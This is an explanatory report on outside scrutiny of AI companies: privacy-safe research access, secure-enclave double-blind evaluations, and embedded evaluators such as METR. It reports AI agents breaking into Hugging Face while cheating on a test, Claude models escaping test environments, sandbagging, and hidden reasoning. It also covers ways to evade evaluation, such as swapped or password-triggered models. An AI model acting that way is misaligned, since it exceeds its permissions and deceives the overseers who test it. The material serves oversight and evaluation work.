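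To protect users, Anthropic relies on minimum group sizes and human review instead of calibrated noise. It gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show "low" frustration and 29% "medium", so the remaining conversation must be "high". Laplace noise would make that inference less certain, but Anthropic doesn't consider the inference a privacy violation unless it exposes something about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

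It also hired privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the released clusters, giving them two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits. They identified no one but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes. Two weeks is short, and a failed attack proves less than a mathematical guarantee, but an attack tests the actual release, including software mistakes that a mathematical guarantee doesn't cover.

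### When the two sides don't trust each other

In both pilots, the companies could let outside researchers study sensitive records without handing the records over, which is useful to a company that distrusts researchers. But this takes a lot of staff time. Anthropic calls its pilot slow and resource-intensive, and is unsure how far it can expand the programme.

Researchers who distrust the company gain much less. LinkedIn could have removed unfavorable rows before loading its data, and Anthropic could have chosen a sample that made it look good. There is no evidence that either did, but the researchers could not rule it out. Concern for its reputation and the risk of a whistleblower probably deter a large company from faking data for a voluntary study.

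A researcher could test whether a platform's log is complete by planting records in it. She could arrange 1,000 sessions that share an unusual feature, then ask the platform how many sessions have it. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ for each row, the answer should be within about 6 of 1,000 if the log is complete. A much lower number would suggest missing data. The test wouldn't catch a company that removed only embarrassing records, and it would fail with a small random sample like Anthropic's. A sample of one conversation in 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the planted sessions. The platform might also object to the artificial accounts.

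Beers and Toner expect that future versions of OpenMined's system could include checks against deleted logs and substituted models. OpenMined has since tried secure enclaves, which can certify what code ran. This certification would assure a researcher that her analysis ran as written, but she would still need evidence that the data loaded into the enclave were complete.

Software cannot make a company take part, as Twitter's departure showed. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to cooperate with important research. Their example is an American bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would make social media companies provide internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. Under such a law, the company would no longer choose which questions researchers could ask. A regulator would still need a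 way to inspect the logs at their source, because a company that has to answer an unwelcome question has more reason to tamper with the data.

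## Testing a secret model inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer, designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. A developer can send its model weights into an enclave and an outside evaluator can send in her test questions, without either seeing what the other sent. OpenMined rehearsed such a test in 2024, using public stand-ins for the secret material. In August 2026, Google announced the first test that used a commercial model and secret questions. The method protects both sides' secrets fairly well if they trust the chip makers, but it does not by itself show that the tested model is the one the company sells.

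### Why evaluators have secrets too

In the LinkedIn and Dailymotion pilot, only the platforms had information to keep secret. A model evaluator may also need to protect its test questions, because sending them through a company's API gives the company a readable copy. That copy may end up in a later model's training data, even by accident, and inflate the model's score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models, and another in which larger models gained more from them.

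Governments may also have questions, for instance about biological weapons, that they cannot show to any company. Beers and Toner add that private auditors could earn a living from their test prompts if they could keep the prompts confidential.

Companies usually promise not to log an evaluator's prompts. According to Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), such promises and contracts have long kept test prompts confidential. If so, an enclave mainly lets evaluators verify confidentiality that they previously had to take on trust.

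### From agreed code to a score

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory, so cloud staff who copied that memory would get only scrambled data.

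The chip also computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each layer of software as it loads. Changing one character of a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The chip then signs the list of hashes to produce an attestation. The attestation is only useful to someone who knows what the hashes should be, so ideally the software is public and anyone can rebuild it and get identical hashes.

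An evaluation then goes roughly as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the code. The developer contributes the program that runs the model, and the evaluator contributes the program that asks the questions. Each can give the other a mock version of its secret file for debugging.
2. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
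3. Each side requests an attestation and includes a fresh random number, which must appear in the reply. This stops anyone from passing off an old attestation as new. If any hash differs from the expected value, the evaluation stops here.
4. The attestation contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The developer uses it to encrypt the weights and the evaluator uses it to encrypt the questions, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
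5. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs it.
6. The agreed result goes to the agreed recipients. The enclave then shuts down, and its memory key disappears with it.

Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, calls this kind of arrangement a "verifiable clean room".

Agreeing on code is difficult when the code contains trade secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive parts. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as basic arithmetic on tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the other side can accept code it has not fully read.

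### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined ran its trial with Anthropic and UK AISI. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from OpenAI, in place of one of its own. UK AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions and answers, in place of a confidential dataset. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud, and PySyft handled the code and the approvals.

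*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, computing the answers and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reaching agreement.

The procedure worked. Both organisations approved the same code, neither handed its file to the other, and only the researcher who had started the run received the result. But the trial could not show how well the protection would withstand a determined attacker, because anyone could already download the files. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial had not reached the central milestone of protecting two organisations' actual secrets. The trial also left UK AISI's evaluation code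 readable by Anthropic and the model's architecture visible to the outside researcher.

All the participants were on a call during those 28 minutes. Charnock and colleagues cite the trial when they say that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. This probably reflects how people ran the trial more than a limit of the hardware, since PySyft had already let LinkedIn and Dailymotion review code in their own time. However, the trial needed direct connections between three systems, which meant changing firewall rules and getting approval from both sides. Two organisations that handled all this by email would probably need days.

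### The first test with real secrets

The 2026 pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google DeepMind's smaller commercial models. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. PySyft again managed the exchange, this time on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100.

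AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the model's answers themselves, so the enclave released full answers, not just a score. OpenMined says Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the pilot. Google's software for running Gemini uses proprietary components, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts, a limit it knew about and accepted. Google also ran the services that sign and verify the attestation, and nobody outside the company could reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system.

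These weaknesses matter more because Google, which was not supposed to see the questions, also owned the cloud. An enclave protects its users from a dishonest cloud provider as long as the provider and the chip maker do not collude. The chip makers, Intel and Nvidia, are separate companies from Google, so the enclave still protected AVERI, but AVERI had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests.

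The report on the pilot gives no scores or running times. Its main contribution is evidence that a large company's lawyers and security staff will allow such a test of a commercial model. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing.

On March 27, 2026, the US government's model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed a research agreement with OpenMined to work on evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work will inform voluntary standards, but names no developer, model or date for a first test. CAISI was not a partner in Google's pilot. It already tests unreleased models under separate agreements with companies (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With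 3 Companies*, 2026), so it may feel less urgency than an evaluator without such access.

### What an enclave costs to run

The most detailed public cost figures come from Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*. Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. To fit the model into memory, they stored its weights at 4 bits each. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with three set-ups without an enclave:

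| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Score on the MMLU exam | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU, based on the prices in Schnabl and colleagues' table. They summarise the cost as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but 21.7 is the ratio between an ordinary processor without an enclave and a GPU. Generating a million tokens for an evaluation would cost $58 and take more than six days in the enclave, compared with $1.20 and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

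Most of this overhead comes from running without a GPU. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured a delay of just under 1% on an H100 enclave, using a model with 32 billion weights and prompts of about 8,000 tokens. The overhead may be higher for short prompts and small models. Nvidia's own figure is below 5%. Computing overhead is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid enclaves for a model that fits on one GPU.

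Larger models are harder to test this way. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which holds at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 H100s, with encrypted connections between them. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe such clusters as their next step.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

After an enclave evaluation, the evaluator holds a signed statement of the form

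$$\text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(H(M),\; H(T),\; R\big)$$

where $H(M)$ is the hash of the model file, $H(T)$ the hash of the test and $R$ the result. This ties the result to one particular file. It does not tie the file to the company's public service. A company could submit a cautious model for testing and sell a different one, and the attestation would still be valid. An honest company could also cause a mismatch by updating its product after the test. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, OpenMined's entry in the British government's collection, warns of such drift whenever an auditor works on a copy. The Google pilot, as published, included no check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google serves to customers.

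The easiest remedy is for the company to publish a signed commitment giving the hash of the file it will serve under a given product name, with dates. The evaluator then checks that the enclave reported the same hash. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. The company could still serve a different file, but it would run a greater risk of being caught, because an inspector or a whistleblower with access to a production server could hash the file there and prove that the company had lied.

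Schnabl and colleagues also put the public service in an enclave. The test enclave publishes its signed result in a public log. When the company later loads a model for customers, the serving enclave computes the model's hash, compares it with the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the test result. A customer who gets a dangerous answer could take that attestation to a regulator.

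This requires a company to run its public service in enclaves, which is a major change. Some have started to do so for their users' privacy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's confidential AI service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Covering all three matters because a new system prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Such a policy would also need to cover safety filters.

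A hash also doesn't show how much a model has changed. If the company compresses its model to save money, the hash changes completely, even if the behaviour hardly does. Schnabl and colleagues therefore add a preparation stage, in which an enclave compresses the model and certifies that the compressed file came from the original. But the certificate doesn't show that the two versions behave alike. In their tests, the 4-bit model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the full-precision one, partly because of the compression, so a result for one version may not hold for the other.

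#### Comparing answers

An evaluator can also check from the outside whether the enclave and the public service run the same model, by sending both the same prompts and comparing the answers. If the company agrees to release the enclave's answers, they can serve as the reference that outsiders normally lack for a closed model. The evaluator should use separate prompts for this check, since the public service would expose her secret ones.

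Suppose the certified model opens its answer to the lock-picking question with "First" 12% of the time, and a substitute does so 24% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\big(0.12 \times 0.88 + 0.24 \times 0.76\big)}{(0.24 - 0.12)^2} \approx 160$$

answers from each source. If the company uses the substitute for only one request in ten, the public rate is 13.2% and she needs about 12,000. In general, a tenth of the substitution takes roughly a hundred times as many answers. She can do better by combining many prompts, or by using log-probabilities where the company offers them.

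Such a comparison can reveal a difference between two models but cannot prove that they are the same. A version that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret password would pass. An honest company may also fail the test because its public service adds a system prompt or a filter that the enclave version lacked. If the company recognises the evaluator's account, it can send her requests to the certified model and everyone else's to the substitute.

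#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For a language model, the company would first publish a commitment $c$, a value that fixes the weights $W$ but does not reveal them. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it would then prove that it knows weights $W$ such that

$$c = \text{Commit}(W) \quad \text{and} \quad y = f_W(x)$$

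where $f_W$ is the model's computation, including any random numbers used to pick tokens. Anyone can check the proof using only $c$, $x$ and $y$. A company that had used different weights could not produce a valid one, except with negligible probability. The guarantee comes from mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip maker.

The obstacle is computing time. The proof has to cover the whole calculation, and a model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as "orders of magnitude slower" than theirs. Even a hundredfold slowdown would make a one-hour evaluation take more than four days.

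But a company could prove only a sample of its answers. It could publish commitments to all of them, and an auditor could later pick some at random and demand proofs for those. If 5% of the answers came from a substitute model, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, no matter how many customers the service had.

These proofs do not hide the evaluator's questions, because the company has to process a prompt to prove anything about the answer. They are therefore better suited to checking a public service than to running a secret test. An evaluator could run secret tests in an enclave and occasionally use proofs to check the public service.

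### What an attestation leaves unproved

Even when memory is encrypted, an attacker who controls the machine may learn something about a computation through side channels, such as the timing of operations or patterns in the encrypted data. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks on enclaves from 2021, 2024 and 2025. The last of these caused the processor to misidentify the memory addresses it was using. Manufacturers can release fixes, though these don't help if the weights have already leaked. Because an attestation includes firmware versions, a careful user can refuse any machine that lacks the fixes.

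Running a model on a cluster adds another possible leak, because the timing of traffic between GPUs may reveal details of the model's design. Beers and Toner write that the foundational research challenges of scaling up are solved and the remaining work is engineering. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, who ran the trial, list this leak among the problems that still need research, which seems the safer assessment.

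Faults in the agreed software may be a more ordinary danger. The security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service and found 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one, the system loaded configuration files after the chip had fingerprinted the software. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those files to load hostile code while the attestation still looked correct. Such reviews are expensive and still leave gaps. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, a similar service, but excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform underneath. Few evaluators could afford a review of that size for one test.

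An attestation also doesn't show what data or methods produced a model, because its hash identifies only the finished weights. An evaluator cannot tell from it whether the company trained the model on leaked test questions, or taught it to underperform when it recognises a test, as the red team did with Cedar in the sandbagging game. Unused questions, like the MLCommons reserve, deal with only the first problem.

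The enclave's security depends on the chip maker. If the secrets inside the chips leak, or the chip maker mishandles the keys it uses for certificates, an attacker could forge attestations. The lowest layers of software are closed, so users cannot inspect them. Trask, Messing and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud operator to target a single customer.

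Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each manufacturer's enclave has an independent 5% chance of being broken. With three manufacturers, there is about a 0.01% chance that all three enclaves are broken, but a 14% chance that at least one is, which is enough to expose the weights and the questions. The choice is harder still for rival states, which may not find any manufacturer they both trust.

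### Why fixed tests fit best

A fixed test leaks very little information. If the enclave releases only the number of correct answers out of 500, there are 501 possible results, which is about 9 bits, less than the 16 bits needed to store a single two-byte weight. Even an evaluator who had hidden a copying routine in her code would need almost 900 billion runs to extract a one-terabyte model. The company can therefore tolerate some uncertainty about her code, provided it controls what the enclave releases.

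Exploratory research lacks this protection because each unexpected finding leads to new code, which needs another approval and releases more data. If each of 20 revisions took as long to approve as the code in the 2024 trial, the approvals alone would take about nine hours, with both organisations present. Automatic rules about which values may leave the enclave could speed this up, but the organisations would have to agree on them first.

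A fixed test can still examine a model in depth. The fine-tuning attack that recovered suppressed biology knowledge was a short, fixed procedure followed by a multiple-choice exam. An evaluator could write the whole procedure in advance, debug it on an open model, and run it in an enclave that releases only the final score. She would have something close to white-box access for one planned experiment, and the company would reveal no more than in an ordinary exam. But she would have to know beforehand what to look for, and if the score surprised her, she would need a new agreement to find out why.

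## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of its own staff. This suits investigations that nobody can fully plan in advance, because an evaluator who finds an odd result in a document can ask for another document or talk to the engineer who wrote the first. In October 2026, Anthropic gave this kind of access to six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator. OpenAI announced a more restricted programme a month later.

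*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR describing its early tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots, and saying it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

### Checking a company's own risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of these reports or single chapters of them. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covers the danger that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might sabotage work on its own initiative.

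Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams, and sample data from its alignment tests. Anthropic staff answered questions in writing and on calls. METR also sent an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or explain, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that METR could see the model's raw reasoning, not just a summary. METR asked Anthropic to show its answers to its employees, some of whom might notice a false one.

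To test the answers further, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is weak reassurance. If one in ten of the employees who knew the subject could have contradicted an answer, interviewing one of those employees at random would have had a 10% chance of revealing the problem. METR would have needed 22 interviews to raise that chance to 90%.

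The written questions achieved more. METR asked how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, so its reasoning would no longer reveal them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was a mistake, and nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

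METR could not verify some information, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model than into its predecessor. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication but changed nothing. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but listed three significant and nine minor issues. An earlier draft had listed six significant and 17 minor issues, many of which Anthropic fixed before the final version.

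METR was harsher in a May 2026 review of a chapter in Anthropic's February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development (R&D). It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the argument overlooked that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

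METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence such as its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published a second review to cover the expected changes but recommended that people read the original. When a company amends its report after criticism, the public version may no longer show the problems that were criticized, so it is useful that METR kept the first review available.

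### Employee-like access at Anthropic

All these reviews started from an argument Anthropic had written, but the arrangement of 15 October lets METR look for problems the company has not described. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

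The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, UA.News reports in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

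NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. A shorter Reuters item on CNA gives much the same list as things Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. The list may well serve both purposes, but whether METR can see the architecture matters because one item on the 2025 checklist was that the model does not do unusually large amounts of computation between visible tokens, where it could reason without leaving any text. If METR cannot see the architecture, it probably still has to take the company's word for that.

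Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | None announced in October |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier | METR |

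SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is due to evaluate models, attack them as an adversary would, and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Faculty presumably starts below the third tier.

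An evaluator working inside the company poses a different risk from a research interface. A download cap can slow the copying of weights, but an evaluator who has read about a training method will remember it after leaving. RAND warns that some secrets can leak through a brief conversation, which applies directly to evaluators who work in the company's offices. Company hardware does, however, reduce the need for documents to pass through METR's own systems. Attackers stole one of METR's API keys in 2026 and later probed its public infrastructure, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

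### What readers get to see

METR published a review of another chapter of the August risk report on 20 October, and two longer pieces on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The second finding suggests that METR was willing to reach conclusions the company might not welcome.

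The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

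Readers cannot check much of this. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers, which is believable because a detailed account of what speeds up research at one company would help its rivals. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, which a sceptical reader would probably want to see first.

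METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to weigh it.

With such a report, the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had described this difficulty six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could simply confirm or refute. She worries that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to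 rely on opaque judgement.

An accountant can check a balance sheet in private because accountants agree on how to do it. Evaluators of AI companies do not yet agree on their methods, so their reasoning needs more public criticism, and redactions prevent some of that criticism. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough that a second team with the same evidence might well have reached a different estimate.

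### Investigating an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such events, covering which questions to answer, what access investigators need and how to share the findings.

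METR wants investigators to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transcripts show what the agents did and how they explained it. Employees can say who noticed, and when. To find out why an agent broke in, an investigator may need to check whether training had rewarded similar cheating, and perhaps repeat part of the training without that reward. In October, METR wrote that people who experiment on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to the codebase and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

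Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit first got two days at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had at most 18 person-days on site, while the blue team in the sandbagging game had the equivalent of 30 person-days for five small models.

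The three investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Their experience suggests that access to more files does little to help investigators who already have more than they can read.

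METR has since begun investigating Anthropic's own incidents, in which Claude models got out of cybersecurity test environments and into outside organisations' systems.

### OpenAI's narrower programme

After Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would match its commitment to employee-level access. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give many of the terms:

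| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful behaviour) | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within it |
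| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second, broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, if they can settle its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the conditions under which these evaluators work. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will see a handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce may report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted version of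 Transluce's findings.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-level access. It is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal, so this restriction keeps the public from seeing results about the systems that people currently have most reason to worry about.

Apollo Research has accepted an unusual rule that it may publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a safety test failed, Apollo can look for the record. If there is no record and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also makes an employee's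 warning least useful when the company never wrote the problem down.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

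Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the programme a retreat from the promise. They may have a grievance against the company, but Transluce's own description supports what they said about the level of access. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

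Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary September 2026 agreement under which Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluations. Google and Meta had already joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot exercise that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Promising to admit evaluators does not settle what they may see, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already made quite different decisions about that.

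### Team size, money and who chooses

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI laboratory. In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomes the arrangement as the kind of oversight people have asked for, but does not address whether six people are enough.

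Whether six people are enough depends on the claim they have to support. METR's reviews show that a small team can find real faults in a written argument. Searching a whole company for problems takes far more work. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". At the pace of the Hugging Face investigation, six people would need about a year to examine them all.

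Payment is a smaller problem for METR than for some of the others. METR accepts no compensation for this work, although companies give it free access to their models. It raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce is also unpaid, but it receives computing, equipment and a place to work. An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company, because it needs permission to do this research.

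Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may meet those criteria, but the letter's standard is stricter and probably better. Companies pay their financial auditors too, and independence rules exist partly because an auditor may go easy on a client to protect other business with it.

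There is a similar doubt about Goodfire, which sells an interpretability platform. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. Such work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a poor basis for telling the public whether they are safe.

Anthropic says the standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company is also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeating an embedded study is difficult because a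 second team would need the same access to the same records. Anthropic could arrange a repeat by giving two evaluators the same question and letting each work without seeing the other's answer.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, which worries some experts Reuters consulted. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Krell uses the comparison to show that METR's team is too small, but the more important difference is that regulators send the bank inspectors, so a bank cannot replace one whose findings it dislikes. Anthropic invited METR voluntarily and could invite a more agreeable evaluator next time.

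## Contracts, jurisdiction and reputation behind researcher access

Technical controls can't make an embedded evaluator forget what she has read, so the company relies on her promise to keep it secret. She may keep that promise because a court could punish her or because she wants to be given access again. Remote access also depends on such promises, since technical controls can fail if the people who hold the passwords misuse them. But an evaluator who wants to return also has a reason to be lenient with the company, and METR has openly described how this affected its work in 2026.

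### What technical controls leave to contracts

The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues gives a detailed list of the dangers. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, and Google supported the project. The report names seven risks of outside access and treats "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result. It pairs most of them with technical controls, which the developer runs, and contract terms, for which both sides are responsible. These are some of the pairs:

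| Risk | Technical control | Contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves, systems that block exports | Duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Access limited to the agreed task | Ban on logging answers for distillation |
| Jailbreaks | Isolated fine-tuning | Responsible disclosure of flaws |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or scope | Duty to report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours |
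| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaving | Duty to report incidents |
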